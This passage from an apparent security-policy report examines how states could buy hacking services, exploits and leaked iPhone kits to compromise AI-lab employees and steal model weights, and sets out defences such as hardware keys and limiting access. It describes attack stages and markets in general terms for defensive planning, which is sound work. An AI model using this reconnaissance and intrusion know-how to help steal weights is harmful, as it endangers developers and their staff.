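An AI developer can require security keys on every work account and disable the alternatives, which should defeat the Indian firms' standard method on those accounts. It has less control over private accounts. Citizen Lab found that the hackers wrote to both work and private accounts. They also went after relatives, including at least one target's child. A researcher who forwards a draft to a private address, or emails a former colleague about work, could expose an algorithmic insight to hackers who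 never access the company's systems. Giving employees security keys for their private accounts would be a cheap precaution.

### Appin, BellTroX and CyberRoot

Rajat Khare and some friends came up with Appin in 2003, and he ran it with his brother Anuj. It taught programming and later cybersecurity. Reuters reports that Appin then set up a team of hackers inside a subsidiary, first for Indian government agencies and, when that work ran out, for private clients. The team wrote some of its own tools. It also bought malware through the freelancing website Elance and used private spyware and exploit services, according to SecurityWeek's account of an analysis by the security firm SentinelOne.

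Appin largely disappeared from the internet after Norwegian researchers linked it to hacking in 2013. By then, former employees had begun starting their own firms. One of them, Sumit Gupta, registered BellTroX in Delhi in May 2013, aged 24. Others registered CyberRoot in nearby Gurugram within a few months. The three companies have shared staff and computer infrastructure, according to court records and security researchers cited by Reuters. Google has linked former employees of Appin and BellTroX to a newer firm, Rebsec, which advertised corporate espionage on its website.

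The strongest legal evidence concerns Gupta. In 2013 he broke into the email accounts of executives at Ocean Avenue, an American company in a dispute with its competitor ViSalus. Two Americans who had worked for ViSalus, one of them a private investigator, pleaded guilty to computer crimes. Prosecutors also charged Gupta, but US authorities never caught him.

That history shows that such firms are easy to start. The tools are simple, employees can take their knowledge with them when they leave, and when one company closes, its former staff can open another. A government that lost its hack-for-hire supplier could replace it much more easily than it could replace Pegasus.

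### What investigators have counted

Citizen Lab's 2020 study of an operation it called Dark Basin was possible because the hackers were careless. In 2017, a journalist who had received phishing emails contacted Citizen Lab. The emails used a link shortener that numbered its links in sequence, so the researchers could find others by working through the numbers. Over sixteen months they tracked 28 of these shorteners and found 27,591 links to fake login pages, many of which contained the target's email address.

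Citizen Lab connects Dark Basin to BellTroX with high confidence. BellTroX staff had tested the phishing links with their own documents, including a CV, and one had posted a screenshot of a fake Facebook page at one of the operation's web addresses. BellTroX's website and a domain associated with the phishing were registered with the same email address. Timestamps in hundreds of the phishing emails also matched Indian working hours, though that alone would be weak evidence.

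Reuters obtained records of the firm's messages from online service providers that the hackers had used, on condition that the providers not be named. SBS's *A 'digital hit-list' reveals how Indian hackers were hired to spy*, which carries the first Reuters story, from 2020, puts the number of targeted email accounts at more than 10,000 over seven years. Reuters's 2022 investigation used a database of over 80,000 emails sent to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020. Experts from Google, LinkedIn and the security firm Mandiant found activity by all three Indian companies in it. The two sets of targets probably overlap, so adding the figures would count some targets twice.

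Both figures count targets, whether or not the hackers got in. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism later wrote that BellTroX had "hacked" more than 10,000 accounts, which goes further than the evidence. Reuters could not establish how many attempts worked. Some did, and Citizen Lab saw the hackers reuse a stolen internal email to approach other people. Two American campaign groups, Free Press and Fight for the Future, said the hackers got into a few employees' accounts but not the organisations' wider networks. This result is probably the most useful one here for an AI developer, although neither group's networks held anything as valuable as a frontier model.

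Google has tracked a loose set of Indian hackers since 2012, many of whom previously worked for Appin or BellTroX. One cluster targeted government, healthcare and telecoms organisations in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It went after private Gmail accounts and also sent out fake login pages for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. These groups therefore sometimes target accounts that control servers, though Google's examples don't show how often they succeed.

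The undercover investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Sunday Times shows how hackers present themselves to potential clients, to whom they have every reason to exaggerate. In early 2022, two reporters flew to Delhi posing as corporate investigators. Rathore told them he had hacked more than 500 accounts, but said before publication that the number was 100 and that he had been "blowing my own trumpet". Another hacker, Utkarsh Bhargava, offered them Pegasus. An Amnesty researcher confirmed that what Bhargava sent was deconstructed Pegasus code, but said a hacker would still have to repackage it and build a system to receive the data. NSO denied any leak.

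### Detectives, lawyers and companies

Most known clients are private. The My Commando logs listed 70 of them, mainly private investigators in the United States, Britain, Switzerland and elsewhere, who asked for hundreds of targets to be hacked. In 2022 Reuters identified 35 legal cases in which Indian hackers tried to get documents from one side or the other. The hackers targeted about 1,000 lawyers at 108 firms. In 2023 the British and French cyber agencies warned the legal profession of similar threats, as the Reuters reporter Satter described.

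Some clients wanted an advantage over a competitor. A customer using the name "Jim H" asked Appin to break into the email of Kristi Rogers, an executive at the security company Aegis, and said he was working for a rival bidder for a $480 million US Army contract. Her husband, Mike Rogers, chaired the House intelligence committee at the time. Appin reported that it had broken into Aegis' network, but Reuters could not verify whether it had reached her account or whether Jim H was really working for a rival bidder.

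A government could place an order through a detective in the same way, and the hackers might never learn who was paying. But the detective would know, and the firms guard their records badly. Many of Appin's clients signed in under their real names, and reporters later read the logs. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator who hired Indian hackers, pleaded guilty in New York in 2022. He had worked for several clients and could have told prosecutors about any of them.

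The client also has to know whom to target. Citizen Lab concluded that Dark Basin's customers had probably supplied detailed instructions, because the messages showed knowledge of informal hierarchies that would have been hard to learn from public sources. A mid-tier state could get much of what it needed to choose targets at an AI developer from professional profiles and published papers, but someone would still have to tell the hackers which researchers' mail was worth reading.

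### Governments as clients

India's use of Appin is the best-supported case. Two former executives, a former Appin hacker and a former senior Indian intelligence official told Reuters that the company worked for the country's foreign intelligence service, the Research & Analysis Wing, and its domestic one, the Intelligence Bureau. Reporters also saw Pakistani officials' stolen passwords and keystroke records. Neither agency answered Reuters' questions, and Khare's lawyers reject any connection between him and mercenary hacking. The evidence comes close to proving the government work, although no official has confirmed it publicly.

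An undated company memo describes "Operation Rainbow", in which Appin supposedly got into Chinese military computers and took information about missiles and radar. Stealing an AI developer's technology would be much more like that than like reading a lawyer's email. Reuters could not confirm the operation, and Appin had an obvious interest in impressing customers.

According to Reuters' sources, Appin stole material for one Indian agency and secretly resold it to another, and several angry agencies cancelled their contracts when they found out. A foreign government that hired hackers to break into an AI developer would run the same risk, because hackers who understood what they had stolen could resell it to someone with more money or more chips.

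The evidence that Qatar was a client is weaker, and its government denies it. The evidence comes mainly from the leaked database of Aditya Jain, a hacker trained at Appin who ran a separate group called WhiteInt. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Qatar hacked the World Cup* (2022) reports that Jain told undercover reporters Qatar was the ultimate client for work on people connected to FIFA, football's governing body. He said the work came from Jonas Rey, a Swiss investigator whose name appears beside a dozen Qatar-related hacks in the database. The targets included Michel Platini, the former head of European football, and critics of Qatar's World Cup.

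Some of the hacking probably took place, because Jain's notes contained the email password of the French politician Nathalie Goulet, which she says only she had known. But the password does not show who paid, and the link to Qatar depends on what Jain said and on the choice of targets. One of the article's reporters, Jonathan Calvert, was on the list of targets. Qatar's lawyers deny that it commissioned hacking. Rey also denies it and says someone gave the journalists falsified information. Jain denies hacking the people named. A former Appin employee told the reporters that Qatar had also been a customer of Appin, which Qatar denies.

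The third case concerns Ras al Khaimah, one of the UAE's seven emirates, whose investment authority had a long legal fight with the businessman Farhad Azima. The security company SecureLayer7, paraphrasing Reuters, says Azima's lawyers found more than 700 malicious emails sent to him and his associates over 16 months and named BellTroX and CyberRoot in court papers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports an allegation in London's High Court that a private investigator, Nick Del Rosso, paid CyberRoot $1 million to hack the emirate's opponents. CyberRoot says the money was for cybersecurity and other computer services, and Del Rosso denies commissioning any hacking.

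The emails are good evidence that somebody persistently targeted Azima. The allegation that the emirate ordered it comes from the emirate's opponent in a lawsuit, and both alleged middlemen deny involvement. If the claim about the payment is true, $1 million would have bought access to at least fifty mailboxes at BellTroX's top price, so a state customer may have been paying for a long campaign.

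### The founders' denials and the lawsuits against publishers

Rajat Khare's lawyers say that he never operated or supported an illegal hacking business, that Appin under him trained students in cyber defence, and that he left partly because rogue actors were misusing its name. They said a 2010 presentation advertising hacking services was forged or doctored. SentinelOne reviewed the company material for Reuters and found no signs of alteration. Fifteen people, including former Appin hackers and clients, confirmed that the communications were authentic. Gupta has said he only helped private investigators download emails from accounts whose login details they already had.

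The dispute has also made the evidence harder to find. On 4 December 2023 a New Delhi court ordered Reuters to remove its investigation, and Reuters complied but stood by its reporting, according to 404 Media's *Reuters Takes Down Blockbuster Hacker-for-Hire Investigation After Indian Court Order* (2023). The order was preliminary and did not settle whether the article was true. RSF's *The Indian cyber-security giant silencing media outlets worldwide* reports that a court reversed the order on appeal ten months later and that Reuters put the article back online.

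Meanwhile, the Association of Appin Training Centers had sent legal letters to other newsrooms that mentioned the story. MuckRock's *The Association of Appin Training Centers is waging a global censorship campaign* says many gave in. Techdirt's *Lawmakers Ask Lutnick To Blacklist Appin* (2026) says Techdirt refused with the EFF's help and never heard from the association again. The association argues that Reuters damaged the reputations of training centres and their students. Reuters disputes this but has written that there is no suggestion that the centres still using Appin's name are involved in hacking. The case against Reuters was still going on in September 2026.

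### The letter of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Sheldon Whitehouse and Republican representative Pat Harrigan asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to put the three firms on the Entity List. Their request covers BellTroX, CyberRoot and Appin's original company, now called Sunkissed Organic Farms, along with its subsidiaries (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026).

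The lawmakers overstate the connection to Qatar. They wrote that "these groups" had worked at the Qatari government's behest against the family of a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, meaning Kristi Rogers. In Reuters' account, Jim H ordered the hacking of Rogers and said his client was a competing security company. The best evidence about Qatar concerns Jain's group, which is not one of the three firms. The lawmakers also mention the Indian order against Reuters' article but not that a court later reversed it.

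Reuters' *US lawmakers call on American government to blacklist three Indian hack-for-hire firms* reports that the Commerce Department, CyberRoot and representatives of Sunkissed did not respond to requests for comment, and that BellTroX could not be reached. Executives of all three firms have denied wrongdoing. No public reply from the department to the lawmakers had emerged by late November. On November 23 the department filed new trade blacklist listings for seven Southeast Asian companies over the suspected diversion of advanced computing products, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, but none for the Indian firms.

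A listing would probably hurt these firms less than it hurt NSO and Candiru, which have kept operating despite being listed. Phishing needs web addresses, rented servers and email accounts, all of which a hacker can get under a false name. Their staff could also move to an unlisted company, much as former Appin staff founded BellTroX and CyberRoot.

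## Exploit brokers, leaked tools and vulnerabilities found by AI

Hack-for-hire firms can do most of their work without exploits, but spyware vendors and teams like Project Raven need a steady supply of them. They buy some from outside, as DarkMatter did for Karma. The exploit trade is probably the part of the market most open to a government that no spyware vendor will serve.

### How an exploit reaches its user

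A researcher who finds a flaw in the iPhone's browser can report it to Apple or sell it. A researcher working alone seldom knows which governments are buying and has no safe way to make a foreign agency pay, so a broker is useful. The broker tests the exploit, pays for it and looks for a customer. The customer may be a spyware vendor, which builds the exploit into a product for several governments, or a government agency, whose own staff must do the remaining engineering.

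Some companies employ researchers and sell directly to governments. The American defence contractor L3Harris created one of them, Trenchant, in 2018 by merging two Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. According to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Azimuth built the tool the FBI used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016. Trenchant sells to the US government and close allies, so a mid-tier state could normally get its products only if someone stole them.

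Buying an exploit is risky. Customers generally cannot inspect one before they pay, as d'Antoine (2026) points out in *Introducing the Half-Day*, an essay for the New York security firm Margin Research. A seller who showed exactly how it worked would be giving it away. But if a customer hesitates, the software's maker may fix the flaw in the meantime.

### Google's count of exploited zero-days

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Google attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began tracking zero-days. It linked at least 10 to Chinese groups, 9 to criminals and none to North Korea, which it had linked to 5 the year before.

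Google bases these attributions on its own research and on public reports it considers reliable. It groups vendors with their customers, so if a police force uses Predator against a journalist, Google counts the zero-day under vendors. The count is therefore a better guide to where exploits came from than to who used them. It also includes only detected zero-days, and Charrier and colleagues think vendors have become better at hiding theirs.

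The count covers flaws rather than attacks, which probably raises the vendors' total. Google found multiple exploit chains in 2025 that used three or more flaws, which helped raise its total for phones from 9 to 15. An attacker who breaks into a company through a network device with badly written software may need only one flaw. Vendors might therefore lead the count even if they carry out no more operations than the state groups.

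Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups affected security products and edge devices, such as the VPN gateways that connect a company's network to the internet, while spyware vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. Renting spyware therefore gives a government a way to reach an AI developer's employees, but to enter through the developer's network equipment, it would have to find an exploit elsewhere.

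### Advertised prices and sale prices

Operation Zero is a Russian broker that supplies the Russian government and openly offers to buy exploits. In September 2023 it said it was raising its prices for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. Court papers show what it agreed to pay one seller, Peter Williams, a Trenchant executive who stole eight of his employer's tools. The table compares these deals with the two Karma purchases.

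| Date | Buyer | What it wanted or bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | DarkMatter | iMessage exploit | About $750,000 |
| October 2016 | DarkMatter | Replacement exploit, other tools and maintenance | Over $1.3 million |
| April 2022 | Operation Zero | First stolen Trenchant tool | $240,000, with more to follow if it worked |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Advertisement for phone exploits | $200,000 to $20 million |
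| November 2023 | Operation Zero | Second Trenchant tool | $2 million |
| June 2025 | Operation Zero | Eighth Trenchant tool | $500,000 in three payments |

Prosecutors have not said which software the stolen tools attacked, so their prices can't be compared directly with those advertised for phone exploits. But the contracts show why an advertised price isn't a sale price. The $20 million presumably applies to a complete way into a current phone, and most sellers have much less to offer. Operation Zero also paid in instalments and made some of the money depend on later updates. Williams's eight contracts promised him over $4 million, but he had received only about $1.3 million when he was caught. Advertising a high price costs the broker nothing if nobody delivers, and it attracts sellers who have something cheaper.

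These are also the prices brokers pay, and a government that buys from a broker will normally pay more. The markup depends partly on whether the government wants to be the only customer. Williams estimated to the FBI that just two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million. That is roughly eight times what Operation Zero had promised him for all eight, which suggests that stolen exploits sell at a steep discount.

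### The theft from Trenchant

Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals-intelligence agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. In April 2022 he contacted Operation Zero under a false name. He kept selling until the summer of 2025, while earning more than $2.25 million from his legitimate job.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had access to everything on that network, including the logs, and carried the code out on a portable device. In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company had just promoted Williams to general manager, and it had him oversee the internal investigation. A subordinate lost his job over the theft. An AI developer that isolates its model weights is likewise exposed to theft by its most trusted administrators.

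Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russian broker Operation Zero, but he kept supplying Operation Zero. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

Who ended up using the exploits is less clear. The US Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", MeriTalk reports. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said that foreign attackers had likely used the tools against numerous victims. Outsiders can't check this because the court agreed to hear the evidence about the harm in private. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that nobody had shown Williams knew they would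 go to the Russian government.

On 24 February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. According to Baker McKenzie, this was the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets. Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero* reports that Zelenyuk had also set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, allegedly in part to get round sanctions on Russian banks. The company would help him do business with customers outside Russia, but its existence doesn't show that he sold anything to the Emirati government.

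### Coruna

Coruna, a collection of iPhone exploits, passed between at least three parties in a single year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five complete chains, which together cover iOS 13, released in 2019, through iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. The kit identifies the phone's model and software version and chooses exploits to match.

In February 2025, Google captured parts of the Coruna exploit kit during an attack by a customer of a surveillance company that Google has not named. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users in one location. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, which attacked iPhone users regardless of location. Their implant searched for cryptocurrency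 wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". They once installed the debugging version by mistake, which is how Google learned the kit's name.

Nobody has publicly shown how Coruna passed from one group to the next. Google thinks there's probably a market in second-hand exploits. The original customer or somebody at the vendor might have sold the kit, or a thief might have taken it, as in Williams's case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the mobile security company iVerify noticed similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. The code's fluent English comments are consistent with that link but are weak evidence for it, since programmers in many countries write good English.

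In February 2025, Google caught Coruna using a browser flaw that Apple had fixed thirteen months earlier. The kit does not work on current iPhone software, and it shuts down if the phone is in Lockdown Mode. An AI researcher who installs updates would have been safe from all three groups as long as those groups relied on this code. But a buyer with good engineers can reuse the kit's techniques with a newly discovered flaw, so the kit keeps some of its value after Apple fixes the flaws it exploits.

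### DarkSword

DarkSword was much newer when it spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a chain of exploits for iOS 18.4 to 18.7 that several unconnected groups used from November 2025. The chain used six flaws, three of which were zero-days when attackers used them.

An unidentified group used DarkSword against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat page. The Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense used it in Turkey, and one of its customers used it in Malaysia. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine added DarkSword to its attacks there. Google doesn't say who developed DarkSword or how its users got it, but it believes they all adapted the same code.

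They varied in skill. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone and sent each phone the right one. The group in Saudi Arabia at one point sent the iOS 18.6 exploit to every phone, whatever version the phone was running, even though the group also had an exploit for older versions. This may have been the developers' mistake rather than the buyer's, but a competent team would have noticed it in testing. The Russian group left a comment in its code suggesting it didn't know whether one of the steps was necessary. A state can evidently run an exploit chain that it doesn't fully understand, but it will waste some of its attacks.

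Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by the time Google published its findings on 18 March 2026. Within a week, somebody had posted a newer version of DarkSword on the code-sharing website GitHub. Apostol (2026), in *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub*, warned that inexperienced hackers could now attack hundreds of millions of devices running older software. DarkSword is easy to adapt because its developers wrote all of it in JavaScript, the ordinary language of web pages, so after the leak a state with a few web programmers could get a working attack on an outdated iPhone for free.

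### iVerify's figures on employees' phones

In November 2026, iVerify published figures on how often it finds these kits. Its conservative estimate is 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer iPhones and iPads it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took*. Criminals seeking passwords or cryptocurrency were behind three-quarters of the detections. One person got a variant of DarkSword when an advertisement loaded on Instagram, and later got a different version from another attacker by clicking a link.

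If that rate applied to a company with 5,000 employees, about five of them would have infected phones. It may well not apply, because people who install a spyware scanner are not typical phone users, and some probably installed it because they already suspected spyware. An AI developer's employees are also more likely than most people to keep their phones updated. iVerify sells phone security, so a high figure is good for its business, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

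iVerify also found DarkSword or Coruna on phones that people used for work. Every one of those phones belonged to somebody at or below the level of managing director. That describes nearly everyone in a company, so it tells us mainly that the attackers weren't picking out chief executives. Such an infection can expose stored passwords and session tokens for work accounts. The researchers knew of no Apple warning to any device on which they had confirmed either kit, presumably because Apple warns people it thinks an attacker has singled out. An AI developer that relies on Apple's warnings could easily miss an employee whom criminals infected at random, and the criminals could sell that access to a government.

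### What a state can get without a vendor

A government that Israeli and European vendors refuse to serve can still approach a broker like Operation Zero, which works outside American and European law. The government may have to pay more, and it has no recourse if the exploit doesn't work or if the broker sells the same one to a rival. It could also wait for an exploit kit to leak. Leaked kits are free, but they mostly work on phones that haven't been updated, so they are more useful against a researcher's relatives or a small contractor than against the researcher.

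In either case, the buyer has to do the vendor's work itself, including repairing the exploit chain after the next update. Iran and North Korea have people who can do this, but free code won't help a poor government much if it has no hackers.

Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean hackers in 2024, so they have been able to find or buy them. It attributed none to them in 2025, which could mean that they turned to other methods or that nobody caught them. North Korean hackers have also reportedly rented malware from criminals. Rented malware can control a computer after somebody has got into it, and it makes an attack look like ordinary crime, but it would not replace an exploit chain for a current phone. Even if the reports are right, they don't show that North Korea can buy the kind of access that a Pegasus customer has.

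### Google's 2026 figures on AI and vulnerabilities

AI is changing this market because language models have become good at reading code and finding mistakes in it. On 30 September 2026 Google published a study of the effect, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports the main numbers:

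| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 in January to August 2026 |
| Average zero-days exploited per month | 8 in 2025 | 11 in January to August 2026 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates as high risk | 28 in all of 2025 | 75 in January to August 2026 |

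Only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 has been seen in an attack, so the doubling in disclosures does not mean that attackers have twice as many useful exploits. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to high-risk flaws that attackers quickly weaponized, "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026). Most of the growth in exploitation came from n-days, flaws that the maker has fixed but some users have not yet patched. Attackers can locate these flaws by comparing the code before and after the fix, and a language model can speed up that comparison.

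Google's averages suggest that zero-days still matter more than this summary implies. Exploited flaws rose from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. If both totals include zero-days, as seems likely, zero-days account for three of the seven extra flaws per month and n-days for four. At the new monthly rate for zero-days, a full year would bring about 130, well above the 2023 record. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who gives two possible reasons for the modest growth in zero-days. Models may not yet be mature enough to find important zero-days in large numbers, or states and brokers may be finding them and keeping them secret. Povolny thinks the second is less likely because so many defenders are searching with the same tools.

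The numbers don't prove that AI caused the increase, and Google says only that attackers may be finding it easier to use AI on n-days. Google has better evidence about what AI finds. Half of the flaws it thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, largely because researchers point AI systems at important software.

Attackers now react quickly to such discoveries. One was a flaw that an AI agent called Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which let support staff and administrators control computers from elsewhere. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Companies that install security fixes once a month would have been too late.

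The study also covers software for running AI models. Researchers disclosed 212 flaws in 2026 in programs such as vLLM and Ollama, which load a model and answer requests to it. Nearly a quarter came from unprotected connections or from ways to make a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. These flaws can let an attacker copy model checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. Google has so far confirmed attacks using only a handful of flaws in AI software. But a government looking to buy access to a model might want an exploit for one of these flaws more than another iPhone exploit.

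### The first zero-day that Google judged AI-built

In May 2026 Google described what it believed was the first zero-day exploit attackers had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. Google worked with the software's developers to disclose the flaw before the campaign could begin, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*.

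Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code. It contained tutorial-like explanations, was unusually tidy, and included an invented severity score like those that security databases assign to real flaws. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person might have found it and asked a model to write the code.

The exploit was also much simpler than a phone chain. The tool's programmer had made an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the rest of the login system, and the exploit used this to skip the second login step. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, but a buyer could get those from a hack-for-hire firm. Even a modest exploit can therefore be valuable when combined with another cheap purchase.

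### From a flaw to a working chain

In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, which sells AI tools for finding software flaws, tested seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. No tested model could find the flaw in May 2026. In July one found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for about $4.

Xint knew that the flaw was there, while an attacker has to search without knowing whether one exists. The test also ended once the flaw was found. An attacker using DarkSword on an iPhone had to exploit five of the six flaws it targets in sequence, and adjust the exploits for each software version.

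The chain must also be reliable. An exploit that fails can crash the program it attacks and leave a record, which is why two of the implants that attackers installed with DarkSword deleted crash reports. A government that attacks one researcher at an AI company may not get many chances before someone examines the phone. Testing the chain takes a collection of phones and a lot of patience, even when flaws are cheaper to find.

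Some attacks need only one flaw. Charrier and colleagues describe one in Samsung's software for opening images that gave attackers access to all the photographs and videos on a phone. The attackers exploited it by sending a picture over WhatsApp, which the victim probably had to tap. Someone using this flaw could steal an algorithmic insight from a researcher's photograph of a whiteboard, but couldn't listen to the meeting through the phone's microphone.

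AI can help with the later steps too. Xint mentions AI laboratories that spend tens of thousands of dollars building exploit chains. It gives no details, and a chain for some other program may be much easier to build than one for a current iPhone. Even so, those sums are far less than the $2 million Operation Zero agreed to pay for one stolen tool. Shaheen, Shively and colleagues (2026), in *New iOS Exploit "DarkSword" and a New Era of Mobile Security*, mention signs of AI-assisted design in DarkSword, so some developers of phone exploits may already use AI.

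### Cheaper discovery and shorter lives

The Atlantic Council argued in May 2026 that AI will help the spyware trade. Until now, only a handful of vendors have maintained a supply of zero-days for iPhones. With AI, less skilled vendors could produce more, new ones could enter the market with less money, and some governments could develop their own tools instead of buying them. Sanctions would also hurt vendors less, because a vendor with lower costs can survive on fewer customers. This would benefit a country like Vietnam, whose suppliers have had weaker ways of breaking into phones.

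d'Antoine describes the opposite pressure. Researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train models on the most popular software, and those models then find flaws that a government may have paid for. d'Antoine calls an exploit a "half-day" if its maker doesn't yet know about the flaw but AI systems are searching the same code so intensively that somebody will probably find it soon. It still works on the day of purchase. The buyer just can't count on it for long, and a rival may already have bought or found the same one.

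If a government searches for flaws itself using a model on an American company's servers, that company might see what the government has found. The government can avoid this by running a model on its own machines, but that model may be less capable.

Both effects are real, and which one matters more depends on how fast the target installs updates. A weak vendor gains against organisations that take months to patch, because it can use AI to turn each published fix into an attack that could work on them. Against a company that updates every phone and server within days, the shorter life of exploits may well outweigh the lower cost of finding them. AI developers ought to patch that quickly, and they can use their own models to search their code for vulnerabilities, but their employees' families and many of their suppliers probably take much longer to update.

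A short-lived exploit, like a cancelled licence, is a bigger problem for a buyer who needs months to reach a model's weights than for one who only wants a researcher's messages. The first buyer might have to replace a lost exploit several times, and each replacement means another purchase and another chance of being noticed.

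## From one compromised employee to the model's weights

To copy the weights, a government that has infected an employee's phone or paid for the contents of her mailbox must still use what it found to get into the company's systems, reach an account or machine that can read the weights, and move a very large file out before anyone stops it. If it wants algorithmic insights instead, it may find them on the phone itself.

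RAND's study of model weights and the study of insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out defences for each stage of this path. They don't show which defences any particular company has, and outsiders mostly cannot find out.

### What the device yields at once

A phone implant can read nearly everything on the phone and listen through its microphone. Some of the most useful material for further attacks looks dull. A calendar shows who meets whom, a group chat shows whose permission people ask for before they change a server, and a contact list supplies private numbers. After reading a few months of an employee's messages, an attacker can write to her colleagues about a real project in her usual tone, which makes the next attack easier. Mailbox access bought from a hack-for-hire firm provides much of the same material, plus any password-reset links that arrive, but no live conversations.

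The phone may also help the attacker log in. It often holds session tokens for email and chat, and it may run the app that produces one-time codes for other accounts. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who headed the RAND team behind the weights study, described research in which malware on a phone used the microphone to work out a password that someone was typing on a nearby computer, because each key sounds slightly different. In principle, a compromised phone near the employee's computer could supply both the password and the one-time code.

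A separate hardware key breaks that combination, because the phone doesn't contain the secret that the login requires. At its second-lowest level of defence, RAND wants employees to use such a key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. A session token from that morning would then not open the storage that holds the weights. A passkey on the phone protects less well against spyware on that phone, so people with sensitive access are better off with a separate key.

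Companies can also use management software to require encryption and recent updates on the phones employees use for work, and to erase those phones remotely. The software probably won't detect a good implant, but it can block phones with outdated software from connecting. The hacked Serbian student was most likely using such a phone.

### From the device to company systems

An employee's phone can normally open only what the company allows, such as email, chat, calendars and some documents. That gives an attacker a lot, but not access to the servers where models run. If the company accepts logins to those servers only from laptops it manages, a login token stolen from the phone won't work there. RAND also requires the company's employees to connect through the internal network or a VPN for any sensitive action.

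The attacker therefore needs access to a laptop as well. To get it, they can write to the employee from a colleague's hacked account or look for a computer that the company doesn't manage. RAND notes that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

An infected work laptop is much more dangerous than an infected phone. It passes the company's device check because it is the employee's approved device. The implant can wait until she logs in with her hardware key, then act within her session. The key still prevents the attacker from logging in from another device, but that matters less if the attacker can work from her laptop.

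RAND's third level of defence is designed for attackers who have access the company didn't expect. It treats someone who controls an employee's laptop much like a disloyal employee. At this level the developer can no longer rely on checking who is logging in and has to limit what anyone can do after logging in.

It can also watch for odd behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that learns what each account normally does and raises an alert when, for example, an account suddenly reads far more data or connects to systems it has never used. An attacker exploring a strange network will tend to do both. One who has read the account owner's messages knows more about where to look and can explore less, which is another reason those dull messages are valuable.

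### Whether the employee's access reaches the weights

Most employees of an AI developer have no reason to read the weights of its best model. Many researchers test their ideas on smaller models, and many other staff never work with model files. The first employee whose device a government infects is therefore likely to be the wrong target for stealing the weights.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that they could not be secure unless the company cut the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

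Nevo's arithmetic supports the first group. He told Rodriguez and Harris that no chief executive of a leading AI company has 50 employees who she can be 98% sure, in each case, wouldn't steal the weights. Even if she did, and gave all 50 full read access, the chance that at least one of them would leak the weights would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

The same calculation applies to hacked laptops. Assuming, for illustration, that a government has a 2% chance of taking over any given laptop, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one of 50, but only an 18% chance of getting at least one of 10. The calculation treats attacks as independent, which they aren't, because an exploit that works on one company laptop probably works on the next. Even so, cutting the number of people with access clearly helps.

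It also helps to require approval from any two authorised employees before the weights can be copied. With the same made-up 2%, the government's chance of controlling enough laptops falls from 64% to 26% for a group of 50, and from 18% to under 2% for a group of 10, so the rule works far better in a small group. It is weaker against hackers than against disloyal employees, because one hacker can operate two laptops, while two disloyal employees have to find and trust each other.

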